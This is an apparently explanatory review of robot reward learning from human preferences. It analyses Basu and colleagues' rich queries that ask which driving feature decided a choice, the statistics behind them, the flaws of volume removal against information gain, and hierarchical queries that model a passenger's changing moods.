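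The model also uses a single rationality coefficient for all features, as if people could judge every feature equally well. The simulator shows the road from above, so a passenger can easily see the distance between cars but may find small differences in speed harder to judge. In its model of comparisons, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate coefficient for each feature.

The idea of a decisive feature depends on the reward being a weighted sum, in which each feature makes a definite contribution. If high speed bothers a passenger only when other cars are near, for example, the reward may depend on speed multiplied by distance. There is then no unique way to split the difference in reward between two trajectories into a part due to speed and a part due to distance. *Tell me why* (2024), which trains reward models on preferences and explanations, describes the method of Basu and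 colleagues as the closest to its own from the human point of view, but says that the linear reward drastically limits that method's use.

Newer methods can still ask which feature decided a choice without using Basu and colleagues' formula. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips of a robot's movement and give reasons for their preference. A neural network learns to predict both the reward and the reasons, so it does not need a fixed rule that links the two. However, the network has to learn this link from examples, while the formula lets a robot use the first answer it gets.

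## What the 2018 simulations showed about learning speed

Basu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated passengers. A program answered the robot's questions using a set of weights that represented a passenger's true preferences. The researchers could then compare the weights the robot learned with the true ones, which is impossible with real people because nobody knows their true weights.

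### Simulated passengers and four measures

The car had the seven driving features and shared the road with one other car on a preset path. The learning algorithm chose questions from a list of 7,000 pairs of trajectories. To make the list, Basu and colleagues combined 19 reward functions with 40 traffic situations, after rejecting reward functions that, for example, encouraged crashes. Every trajectory was optimal under some reward function, so each question was in effect a choice between two driving styles.

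One version of the robot asked only for comparisons and the other asked rich queries. The researchers ran both with 20 different sets of true weights and a budget of 0 to 40 questions. They used four measures:

- The probability of the true weights is the share of the robot's belief that lies on exactly the right candidate.
- The probability near the truth is the total belief in all candidates whose dot product with the true weights is above 0.9. If every set of weights is an arrow of length 1, these are the arrows within about 26 degrees of the true one.
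- The dot product compares the true weights with the robot's most probable candidate. For arrows of length 1, it reaches 1 when they point the same way.
- Regret measures the driving that results. In a set of test situations, the car drives the best trajectory under the weights it has learned. Regret is the average amount by which that trajectory falls short of the best possible one, judged by the true weights.

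A car can have wrong weights and no regret, if the errors never change how it drives.

### Passengers who never make a mistake

In the first experiment, the simulated passengers always chose the better trajectory and always named the feature with the largest contribution. The robot's model of the passengers matched this behavior exactly. Rich queries did better on all four measures, but by very different margins. The last column, calculated from the F statistics, gives the share of the variation due to the type of question, after setting aside the variation due to the true weights and the number of questions.

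| Measure | F(1, 778) | p | Share of remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights | 374.02 | < .0001 | 32% |
| Probability near the truth | 33.60 | < .0001 | 4% |
| Regret | 10.14 | < .01 | 1.3% |
| Dot product | 4.89 | .02 | 0.6% |

Answers about features greatly raised the probability the robot gave to the true weights, but its best guess was only slightly closer to them and its driving only slightly better. Of these three measures, the probability matters least to a passenger. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. A robot can therefore keep narrowing its belief about the weights long after its driving has stopped improving.

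The p-values are probably also too small. The figure of 778 fits a test on 800 data points (20 sets of weights × 20 numbers of questions × 2 methods). But the 20 points on one learning curve are not independent, since a good early question improves every later point. A stricter test would treat each set of weights as one observation, and the small difference in the dot product might not be significant under that test.

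Basu and colleagues' averaged curves show that learning was faster with rich queries, across 20 questions for passengers who make no errors and across 40 for passengers who do. They do not report how many questions a rich query saves, and the curves in Basu's dissertation do not allow a reliable estimate because the axes have numbers only at their ends.

The axis for the probability of the true weights starts at 0.0005, which suggests that the robot began with about 2,000 equally likely candidates. If people answered without error, finding the right one would take at least 11 comparisons, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 1,024 candidates. Three error-free rich queries could be enough, because three answers with 14 possibilities each can distinguish 2,744. The real saving in queries would be smaller, since no list of pairs splits the candidates so evenly.

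### Passengers who make mistakes

The next experiment used rationality coefficients based on a small pilot study with real people. Chance now affected the answers, so the researchers ran each method 100 times for each set of weights. Rich queries were again better on all four measures, with every F above 335 and every p below .0001.

These F values are large mostly because there is so much data. With about 100,000 degrees of freedom, an F of 335 corresponds to only about 0.3% of the remaining variation, so the smallest of the four effects could be tiny. Errors also slowed learning severely. In the dissertation's plots, the axis for the probability of the true weights goes up to 1 for error-free passengers but ends below 0.02 for passengers who make mistakes, even though those plots cover twice as many questions.

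The test of the two methods was also not entirely fair. In the pilot study, people's choices between trajectories followed their weights more closely when they also answered feature questions. The estimated β was 5.65 with the questions and 1.6 without them, so the simulations used a different β for comparisons in each method. The results therefore mix the effect of the information in the feature answers with the effect of more accurate comparisons. The second effect can be large. In the earlier example of a reward difference of 1 in either direction, raising β from 2 to 5 doubles the information in a comparison, from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. Rich queries could therefore have led to faster learning even if the feature answers had carried no information.

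It is unclear which method had the more accurate comparisons. The caption of one plot from these runs gives a β of 5 for comparisons alone and 2 for comparisons in rich queries, the reverse of what the text suggests. Basu's dissertation repeats the caption unchanged. The two numbers look like rounded pilot estimates with their labels swapped, in which case the difference in β favoured rich queries. If the caption is correct, rich queries did better despite less accurate comparisons, which would make the result more impressive. Using the same β for both methods would have avoided the problem.

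### When the robot misjudges its passenger

A robot will rarely know exactly how reliable its passenger is. In a further experiment, the robot always assumed a β of 2.5 for feature answers, while the simulated passengers' actual β ranged from 0.01 (almost random) to 30 (almost error-free). All the passengers compared trajectories without error. The robot learned about as well as from comparisons alone when the feature answers were almost random, and about as well as from error-free passengers when the answers were very accurate.

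This is the clearest evidence that the feature answers themselves help, because the accuracy of the comparisons did not vary. Basu and colleagues also conclude that assuming a β of 2.5 is cautious, since the pilot study suggested 3.8.

But the experiment probably understates the danger of overestimating how well a passenger names features. A robot that assumes a β above zero treats even a random answer as evidence. In the worked example, H1 puts most weight on distance, H2 puts most on lane-keeping, and the robot assumes a β of 2. Suppose the owner has the weights of H1 but names features at random, and over three showings of the same pair names speed, distance and lane-keeping once each. Those three answers multiply the odds of H2 against H1 by about 12. In the 2018 experiment, the comparisons were error-free, so they could still remove wrong candidates and limit the damage. Basu and colleagues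 did not simulate a passenger who makes mistakes in comparisons and is also worse at naming features than the robot assumes.

### One question or two

In all these experiments, a rich query counts as one question, although the passenger gives two answers. Twenty rich queries therefore take as many answers as 40 comparisons. The runs with errors go up to 40 questions, so the researchers could have compared those two points directly, but they did not report the result.

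If passengers make no errors, rich queries should yield more information than comparisons, even per answer. A rich query can yield at most 3.8 bits, or 1.9 for each of its two answers, while a comparison can yield at most one. With errors, the advantage can almost disappear. In the worked example, a rich query gave 0.47 bits, or 0.24 per answer, and a comparison gave 0.20.

Counting answers is unfair to rich queries, though, because a feature question requires no extra watching, so time would be a better unit. If a new comparison would be as informative as the last one, the feature question in the worked example is worth asking if it takes less than about 1.4 times as long as watching and comparing a pair. That is a generous limit for clips of several seconds. The simulations didn't measure time, so they show that a feature question adds information to a pair the passenger has already watched,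 but not that it saves the passenger time.

### Passengers who say "I don't know"

Basu and colleagues also let the simulated passengers skip the feature question. A passenger said "I don't know" when the answer model gave each of the seven features a probability between about 8% and 21%. That range is 1/7, or 14.3%, plus or minus 6.6 percentage points, a margin suggested by the pilot study.

The researchers also tried to account for this behaviour when choosing questions. For each pair, the robot predicted whether the passenger would skip the feature question and, if so, counted only the volume that the comparison would remove. The table shows the results after 40 questions, averaged over 100 runs with a single set of true weights.

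| | Probability of the true weights | Probability near the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers always name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Passengers may skip, question selection ignores this | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Passengers may skip, question selection predicts this | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9 for the same quantity. Either way, allowing "I don't know" helped, probably because it removed the feature answers that were closest to guesses. But the gain from 0.012 to 0.016 is modest and may not hold for other weights. When the robot predicted the skips, it performed about as badly as if it had never asked about features, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that volume removal works poorly with this model of the passenger, but did not investigate further.

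### Why a useless pair can get the highest score

A year later, a flaw in volume removal suggested a possible explanation. If p is the probability that the robot gives to an answer, averaged over its belief, the score of a pair under Basu and colleagues' version of the rule is

Σ p (1 − p) = 1 − Σ p²

The score is highest when all the answers are equally likely. For a rich query with 14 possible answers, the maximum is 13/14. Answers can be equally likely because the robot does not know the passenger's weights, or because the passenger cannot tell the trajectories apart and answers at random. The score is the same in both cases, but the robot learns something only in the first.

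In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories always get the highest possible score for a comparison. The argument also applies to rich queries. With identical trajectories, every difference Δ is zero, so the model gives each trajectory a probability of 1/2 and each feature 1/7. All 14 answers are then equally likely whatever the passenger's weights are, so the pair scores 13/14.

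The next table shows how the scores could vary across three invented pairs. In the nearly even pair, every candidate gives each trajectory 50%. It also gives one feature 22% and the other six 13% each, a gap just large enough to prevent an "I don't know". In the clear pair, every candidate implies one definite answer, and the robot considers six answers equally likely.

| Pair | Score | Score when the robot predicts "I don't know" | Bits the answer would provide |
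|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Nearly even | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0 |
| Clear | 0.833 | 0.833 | 2.6 |

When the robot predicts skips, it stops choosing the identical pair. It then chooses the nearly even pair, which is just as useless, over the clear one. This could explain why a more accurate model of the passenger did not help. It does not fully explain why the results became so much worse, because the simpler version of the rule also favours useless pairs. Basu and colleagues did not test either point. A list of the pairs each version chose would show whether the flaw was responsible.

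Some indirect evidence suggests that the flaw affected the 2018 experiments. The researchers noticed that their algorithm chose pairs with "low norms", meaning small overall differences in the features, and thought this made the feature answers more useful. But small differences also make all the answers nearly equally likely, which is what volume removal rewards.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule often works in practice because the search for the best pair is difficult and tends to stop early, at a merely good pair that may be informative. A robot that chooses from a fixed list can score every pair, so it doesn't benefit from stopping early. Two reward functions can easily produce almost the same trajectory on a quiet road, so the list of 7,000 may well have contained nearly identical pairs.

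The flaw should leave the error-free runs largely unaffected, because a passenger who never makes mistakes gives a definite answer unless there is an exact tie. In the runs with errors, it may have slowed both methods, since identical trajectories also get the top score when the query asks only for a comparison. The results don't show which method it slowed more, which is another reason the size of the advantage for rich queries is uncertain.

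### Choosing questions by information gain

Volume removal can also select questions that are too hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, starting with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because that divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 2 and 8 divides the range at the same point and is much easier to answer.

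Their remedy is information gain, which Basu and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative but not used. The expected gain from a question q is

I(θ; a | q) = H(a | q) − E[H(a | θ, q)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the robot's belief. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own difficulty in choosing. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. With identical trajectories both terms of a rich query are log₂(14), or 3.8 bits, so the gain is zero. The rule therefore chooses the clear pair in the table. It needs about as much computation as volume removal.

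Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules, information gain and volume removal, on comparison questions in four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm, with 100 random sets of true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially at the start. Adding an "About Equal" answer improved volume removal, since identical trajectories no longer get the top score, but information gain was still better.

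In the user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05). Participants had first ranked the features by importance to make their answers more consistent, so their choices may have been more consistent than an ordinary passenger's.

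Neither this study nor the 2018 one tried information gain with decisive-feature questions. It might matter more there because a rich query has more possible answers than a comparison, and volume removal scores a query higher when the predicted answers are spread over more options. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for preference-based learning, reports that volume removal is ill-posed as an optimisation problem. *CRED* (2026) uses information gain to choose comparisons for robot navigation, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses it to choose pairs for a robot arm.

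Information gain also offers a way to settle the budget problem. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a similar rule for a robot that can ask a person for either a preference or a demonstration of a skill. A car could use the same calculation to choose between adding a feature question and showing another pair of trajectories, although someone has to decide how many seconds of a passenger's time one bit of information is worth.

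Bıyık and colleagues tested a query cost that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret. This would be counterproductive for a rich query, because if distance is almost the only thing that differs, the robot can already predict which feature the passenger will name.

Later work has questioned information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* claims a guarantee for it like the one for volume removal, but Ellis and colleagues report that a later article by the same group says no theoretical guarantee is known. They also object that information gain rewards reducing uncertainty about every weight, even one that hardly affects behaviour. In driving, for example, it could lead to questions about the weight against driving backwards, even if no plausible value of that weight would make the car reverse. Their alternative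 scores a question by how closely the remaining candidate rewards would agree on behaviour, for example on how they rank a set of trajectories. In a simulation with 15 features and 50 random sets of weights, the rewards learned this way transferred better to a new setting than those learned with information gain.

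## Accuracy and effort of the people in the 2018 study

Some of the passengers that Basu and colleagues simulated made mistakes, at rates taken from a pilot study with "a few real users". In the pilot, they first estimated each participant's reward weights, then showed the participants pairs of trajectories in different traffic situations and found the rationality coefficients that made their answers most probable. In the main study, which followed the simulations, ten students judged the driving that each method had learned.

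### How reliable the pilot participants seemed

The gap between the two estimates of β for comparisons, 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them, surprised the researchers. The table shows how often the logistic model predicts that people with each β would choose the worse trajectory.

| Difference in reward | Errors at β = 1.6 | Errors at β = 5.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 20% |
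| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% |

When two trajectories are almost equally good, people make many mistakes at either value of β. At a difference of 1, they make a mistake about once in 6 choices if β is 1.6 and about once in 285 if it is 5.65.

The estimate of β for feature answers was 3.8. At that value, a person deciding between two features whose contributions differ by 0.5 would name the one with the smaller contribution 13% of the time. At 2.5, the value used in the simulations, they would do so 22% of the time.

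A higher β for comparisons does not necessarily mean people gave fewer wrong answers. The algorithm for rich queries favoured pairs with small overall differences in features, which usually differ little in reward too. At a β of 5.65 and a reward difference of 0.28, the error rate is 17%, the same as at a β of 1.6 and a difference of 1. Basu and colleagues report the coefficients but not the share of choices that agreed with the participants' weights, so people may have made just as many mistakes with both methods.

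One very consistent participant can also raise the average β a great deal. For example, four people with a β of 1.6 and one with a β of 22 have an average of about 5.7. If all of a person's choices agree with the estimated weights, the most probable β is infinite, and the search returns the highest value it tries.

### Easier pairs or more careful answers

Basu and colleagues suggest that the two methods may have chosen different kinds of pairs. Pairs chosen for rich queries differed in very few features, which may make them easier to compare. Someone who sees two cars that differ only in speed only has to decide which speed is better. If the cars also differ in lane position and distance to other traffic, the person has to weigh three things. The logistic model doesn't account for this difficulty because it uses only the total difference in reward. If people find simple pairs easier, their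 β will be higher on those pairs.

Other studies support the idea that the choice of pairs affects how easy the questions feel. People found comparisons easier when Bıyık and colleagues' robot chose them by information gain, although it asked no feature questions. In the user study of *CRED*, 25 people rated how easy it was to choose between a robot's trajectories. On a seven-point scale, they gave 6.0 to the pairs CRED had produced and 5.0 and 4.5 to pairs from two other methods. However, people could still give wrong answers to comparisons that feel easy.

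The other explanation is that the feature question itself made people better at comparing. Pilot participants tended to believe this, giving an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether answering feature questions had improved their ability to compare the trajectories. A passenger who expects to name a deciding feature may look more carefully before choosing. People also learn from the questions which features the car considers, and they can use that knowledge on later pairs. But a feature question that comes only after a choice cannot improve that choice.

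The pilot cannot separate these explanations because the robot changed the pairs and the questions together. To separate them, researchers would have to show some people the pairs chosen for rich queries without the feature question, and show others ordinary comparison pairs with it. *Asking Smarter Questions* used a similar design in 2026 to separate the effect of the robot's starting belief, which influences the pairs it chooses, from the effect of telling people which feature to look at.

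The gap could also come from how the researchers measured it. They did not know the participants' true weights, so any error in the estimated weights makes a consistent person look unreliable. Suppose the estimate is about 26 degrees from the true weights, the limit for counting as near the truth in the simulations. If the pairs differ in all directions equally often, the estimated and true weights rank the trajectories differently in about 14% of pairs, so a person who never makes a mistake appears to be wrong that often.

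This problem is probably smaller for the pairs chosen for rich queries. If two trajectories differ only in distance to other cars, the estimated weights predict the right choice as long as the sign of the distance weight is correct, but if they differ in five features, the prediction also depends on the sizes of all five weights. Participants could therefore have seemed more accurate with rich queries even if the questions and the simpler pairs had made no difference to them.

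Researchers can avoid the problem by telling people which reward function to use. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants received five reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each one. The interface displayed how long the robot had spent on each colour, to help people decide which trajectory better fitted the reward. The researchers therefore knew the right answer to every comparison. But this method measures how well people apply a given rule, whereas a passenger has to consult their own preference. Showing people the same pair twice would be another way to measure consistency, and it requires no estimate of the weights.

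### Ten students and two learned cars

The main study had 10 participants, all undergraduate or graduate students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 comparisons and 20 rich queries. They could skip a question when unsure, because skipping had helped in the simulations. From these answers, the robot learned two reward functions for each person, one per method.

Basu and colleagues then compared the two reward functions in 10 test scenes. In each scene, the participant saw the best trajectory under each function, chose one and rated both. Participants chose the trajectory from the reward function learned with rich queries 74% of the time.

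If everyone made a choice in every scene, this is 74 choices out of 100. A hundred independent coin tosses would almost never produce such a large majority, but the choices were not independent, since each person compared the same two reward functions ten times. At the other extreme, if each participant always chose the same car, the study would amount to ten results. By chance, ten results would split at least 7 to 3 in either direction about a third of the time, and at least 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these extremes. The researchers note that most participants preferred the car trained with rich queries, but do not give figures for each person.

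The ratings favoured rich queries on all four statements. As in the table for the simulations, the last column gives the share of the remaining variation due to the type of question.

| The participant's view of the trajectory | F(1, 175) | p | Share of remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches what I want the car to do | 11.52 | < .001 | 6% |
| It is what I would expect the car to do | 10.00 | < .01 | 5% |
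| I would like to ride in the car | 14.41 | < .001 | 8% |
| It is the right combination of safety and efficiency | 15.05 | < .001 | 8% |

These effects are moderate. With ten people, ten scenes and two trajectories, there are 200 ratings per statement, so the F values correspond to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between the two methods. As in the simulations, the p-values are probably too small, because the analysis treated the ratings almost as if each came from a different person. Someone who thinks a car does what they want will usually want to ride in it, so the four statements overlap and are better treated as one result than as four.

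Still, this is the paper's most important result for a passenger. Real people judged the resulting driving, rather than programs that follow the researchers' own formulas, and they preferred the car that had asked about features. The study included no third car for comparison, such as one with a standard driving style, so it does not show how good the preferred car was in absolute terms.

### Twice as many answers

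As in the simulations, a rich query counted as one question, so the robot got up to 40 answers from each participant's rich queries but only 20 from the comparisons. The 74% therefore does not show that 20 feature questions are more useful than extra comparisons. Basu and colleagues do not report how many questions people skipped.

The fair number of extra comparisons depends on how long each kind of query takes. Suppose a passenger needs 13 seconds to watch and compare a pair and 5 seconds to name a feature. Twenty rich queries then take six minutes, which is enough time for almost 28 comparisons. With equal time, the comparison-only robot would have had about eight more questions, and the gap between the cars might have been smaller.

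The same ten people used both methods, which is useful in such a small study because differences in how generously people rate don't affect the comparison. But participants could easily tell the methods apart while training the cars, since only one asked for reasons, and someone who has explained their preferences to a robot may expect it to drive better. The statements about the test scenes referred neutrally to "Trajectory X", but Basu and colleagues do not say whether participants knew which method had produced which trajectory.

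They also do not say in what order people used the methods. Participants who answered the rich queries last would have had more practice with the simulator, and those who answered them first could have used what they learned about the features in the later comparisons. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, a 2024 study of spoken-style corrections for a robot arm, had five of its ten participants start with each method to reduce such effects.

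Expectations matter even more for the questions participants answered at the end of the session. They found the robot that asked about features more intelligent, effective and trustworthy than the one that asked only for comparisons. This may reflect better driving, but a robot that asks sensible questions can also seem intelligent before it drives. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants ranked Simon's feature questions as the smartest even though Simon did not learn from the answers.

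### What participants thought of the questions

After the test scenes, participants rated their agreement with five statements about the feature questions on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the strongest.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Answering feature questions was useful | 5.8 |
| Feature questions made the working of the car more transparent | 5.9 |
| Feature questions improved my ability to compare trajectories | 6.3 |
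| The method with feature questions was annoying | Not reported |
| I liked it when I did not have to answer feature questions | Not reported |

The two statements most relevant to effort have no reported score. Basu's 2019 dissertation repeats the other numbers but does not add the missing ones. The paper gives an average of 6.0 for all the statements about the experience, but this is exactly the average of the three reported scores, so it may cover only those three. If it covers all five, with the scores for the two negative statements reversed, those two averaged 2.0 on the original scale, meaning that people clearly disagreed with them.

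Basu and colleagues describe the answers to the last statement as agreement that feature questions would help the car learn, "even if it was extra work". But the statement was only about whether people liked not having to answer. A participant could like not having to answer and still think the questions were worth the effort, or dislike the questions without finding them hard.

The high score for comparing also reflects participants' belief about their accuracy rather than a measurement of it. People can be wrong about their own behaviour in a car. In an earlier driving study by some of the same researchers, about half of the students could not tell which driving style was closest to their own. The researchers could have checked the belief in the main study, which collected 20 comparisons of each kind from each participant, but they do not report a new estimate of β. The participants were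 students who were comfortable with the features, and older passengers or people with no interest in how the car works might have found the questions less helpful.

### What the effort claim rests on

The evidence that rich queries are easy to answer consists of these opinions, which participants gave after the session. The study did not measure how long people took to answer or use a standard workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate a task's mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and their own performance. The CRED study and *Asking Smarter Questions* both used this questionnaire. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, people reported a lower workload when the robot named the feature to look at.

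How hard people rate a task doesn't always match how long it takes them. When Raghavan and colleagues had people mark words and label documents, marking a word took about a fifth as long as labeling a document, but people rated it slightly harder. Similarly, a decisive-feature question might take only a few seconds but tire people after twenty pairs, or it might feel pleasant but slow them down.

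Answer times would also have helped explain the pilot's result. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that researchers can record them with almost no overhead and without disturbing the user. People decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the paper's method uses this to learn reward functions from fewer choices. The paper tests it on preferences between images, not robots. In the pilot, faster comparisons with rich queries would have suggested that the pairs were easier, while slower ones would have suggested that people were looking more carefully because they expected a question about features. Answer times alone would not settle the matter, since both effects could occur together and cancel out.

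### Timing feature feedback since 2018

No robot study since 2018 seems to have timed the decisive-feature question against a plain comparison. The closest evidence comes from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, where ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. They gave 20 answers by comparing pairs of trajectories and 20 by typing how a single trajectory should improve.

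Typed feedback about features took 11.3% less time per question on average than comparisons, although the times varied more. Nine of the ten participants considered typed feedback time-efficient, and only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found typed feedback convenient.

The time saving probably comes from watching one trajectory instead of two, and a rich query does not offer that saving. The time people spent thinking and typing can be roughly estimated by assuming that the recorded times include the watching and that the trajectories are about equally long. Watching one trajectory then takes at most half the time of a comparison. The whole typed answer takes 89% of that time, so thinking and typing take at least 39% of it. If choosing between two trajectories takes as long as watching one of them, thinking and typing take about 55%.

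If naming a feature took that long, 20 rich queries would take as long as about 28 to 31 comparisons. The time spent naming a feature would still be well below the worked example's limit of about 1.4 times the length of a comparison. Choosing from a list of seven features should also be faster than typing a sentence. Outside robotics, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) recorded the total time people spent choosing between mushrooms and found that asking about every feature took longer than comparisons alone.

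## Hierarchical queries in 2019 and the idea of asking about the feature first

In 2019, a year after the rich query, Chandrayee Basu and a partly new group that included Bıyık introduced the hierarchical query in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*. A hierarchical query is a chain of comparisons used to learn how a passenger's preferences change during a drive. It contains no question about features, although its name sounds as if the robot first asks which feature matters most and then asks for a comparison within that feature.

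### One scene and two comparisons

The methods so far assume that a passenger's weights stay the same. But people who usually keep a generous gap may get impatient behind a slow car and accept a manoeuvre they would normally avoid. In the paper's example, a white car forces its way in front of the passenger's car. The passenger prefers to slow down and let it in, but finds this frustrating. In a later question about a similar situation, the same passenger prefers to block the other car. A robot that assumes one set of weights has to treat one of these answers as a mistake.

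A hierarchical query tries to capture the change within a single question:

1. The passenger watches an opening clip and does not have to answer anything. The researchers assume that people's mood depends on what they have just experienced, so the clip gives every query a fresh start.
2. The passenger compares two trajectories that both continue from the end of the opening clip.
3. The passenger compares two more trajectories, which both continue from the end of the one they chose in step 2.

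A passenger who let the white car in therefore makes the next choice from behind it. Each query uses five clips and gives the robot two answers.

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues note that, according to earlier theoretical work, pairwise comparisons can identify only a single reward function, however many the robot asks. A passenger who chooses A over B half the time, for example, may be indifferent, or may strongly prefer A in one mood and B in another. The researchers get around this by also modelling what makes a person's preferences change.

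### Calm weights, rushed weights and a switch

In the model, the passenger has two moods, which the researchers call modes, each with its own reward weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Their example is calm and rushed driving. Within a mode, the passenger chooses between two trajectories according to the usual logistic curve, with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1.

A further set of weights describes the switch. The idea is that people look back at what just happened and ask themselves which mood would have served them better. Someone whom another driver has just cut off might think that a more aggressive driver would have left no room, and become more aggressive. If c is the clip the passenger has just watched and φ(c) is its list of feature totals, the probability of being rushed in the next comparison is

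P(rushed | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · φ(c)))

where α contains one switching weight per feature. A positive weight means that more of that feature makes the passenger more likely to be rushed.

The next table shows an example with an invented passenger and two features. The switching weights are −0.4 for speed and +0.8 for closeness to other cars, so slow driving and close encounters both make the passenger impatient. When the passenger is calm, the reward weights are 0.3 for speed and −0.8 for closeness. When the passenger is rushed, they are 0.8 for speed and −0.3 for closeness. After each clip, the passenger chooses between hanging back and closing the gap. Hanging back lowers the totals for speed and closeness by 3 each.

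| | After a quiet stretch | After a car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Total speed in the clip | 4 | 1.5 |
| Total closeness in the clip | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| α · φ(c) | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Probability that the passenger is rushed | 23% | 95% |
| Probability of choosing to hang back | 67% | 21% |

If both situations are equally common, this passenger hangs back 44% of the time. A robot with a single set of weights would conclude that the passenger has almost no preference, although in each situation the passenger follows a clear preference 82% of the time.

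The general model also allows for habits of mood. The designer supplies a matrix of how natural each switch is, so that a defensive driver, say, moves to a neutral mood more easily than to an aggressive one. In the experiments, the researchers made all switches equally natural, which has a consequence they do not discuss. The old mood drops out of the formula, and the probability of a pair of answers becomes a simple product:

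P(a₁, a₂) = m(a₁, c₀) · m(a₂, c₁)

Here c₀ is the opening clip, c₁ is the trajectory the passenger chose in the first comparison, and m(a, c) is the probability of answer a averaged over the two moods, weighted by the chance of each mood after clip c. In this version, the passenger's mood during the first comparison affects their mood during the second only through the trajectory they chose.

It also means that the robot could learn exactly as much from two separate questions, each with one comparison and the right clip before it, as from the chain. The chain saves a little watching, since it takes five clips instead of six. It would matter more if moods persisted, which the general model allows but the experiments did not try.

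With five features, the robot has to learn 15 numbers instead of five, because there are two sets of reward weights plus the switching weights. It starts by treating all allowed values as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each query. Swapping the labels of the two moods would leave every probability unchanged, so the researchers fix the sign of the first switching weight to tell the moods apart.

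The robot chooses queries by volume removal, so the method has that rule's known flaw of giving identical trajectories the top score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers, restates the method and suggests using information gain to avoid the problem, but reports no test of that combination.

### Hundreds of questions for simulated passengers

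The simulations measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, separately for each mood and for the switching weights. The results are averages over five simulated passengers per experiment, without statistical tests.

The first experiment left out driving and used random feature values that a real car might not be able to produce. The passengers were always in the more probable mood and always chose the better trajectory. The robot's estimates converged over 600 queries without active selection of questions.

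The researchers then used a driving simulator with the features from 2018, except the terms for staying in the right lane and against driving backwards. The robot chose from 10,000 stored, randomly generated queries. The researchers expected active selection to beat random selection. It sped up learning, but clearly only for one of the two moods. They still describe the hypothesis as supported.

When passengers made mistakes, the curves ran to 2,000 queries. The robot learned both sets of reward weights and, more slowly, the switching weights. Slower learning is expected under this model, since the robot never observes a mood directly and has to infer it from unreliable choices. The robot also learned a mood's weights faster if the passenger was in that mood more often. In one comparison, the first mood's weights converged faster for passengers in that mood 60% of the time than for those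 in it 39% of the time.

These are far more queries than a passenger would put up with. Six hundred queries require 3,000 clips and 1,200 answers. If each clip lasted five seconds and people answered instantly, watching the clips would take more than four hours, and 2,000 queries would take almost 14. The simulations of the rich query used at most 40 questions.

### Ten people who hardly changed

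In the user study, the researchers first learned a general set of weights from 50 hierarchical queries. They used the resulting belief as the starting point for each of the ten participants so that the robot would begin with a reasonable idea of legal driving. The paper does not report how many queries each participant then answered.

Next, participants rated cars. In each question, they watched a clip to set the mood and then five trajectories, and for each trajectory they rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale. Two trajectories were the best under the participant's two learned sets of weights. Two more came from the same weights with random changes of about half the weights' size, and the fifth came from weights with changes about four times as large as those. The researchers restricted the smaller changes so that the cars would stay on the road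 and avoid collisions.

Participants rated the cars with the learned weights highest, and the difference was statistically significant. The car with the most heavily altered weights came last. Even moderate changes to the weights made the ride less appealing, so the robot had learned something real about what people want from a car.

It is less clear whether people have two moods. For each participant, the researchers calculated the average reward under each of the two learned sets of weights, and the two averages differed by 6% to 12%. Participants sometimes preferred the car for one mood and sometimes the car for the other, but their ratings did not depend significantly on the mood the opening clip was meant to create.

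The percentage is a weak measure of how different two moods are. Suppose speed and distance to other cars have the same average value. A calm passenger with weights of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for distance then gets the same average reward as a rushed one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is 0%, although the two would often choose opposite trajectories. The weights themselves are better evidence that the moods were similar. The researchers found that each person's weights pointed in broadly the same direction across moods and differed somewhat in size.

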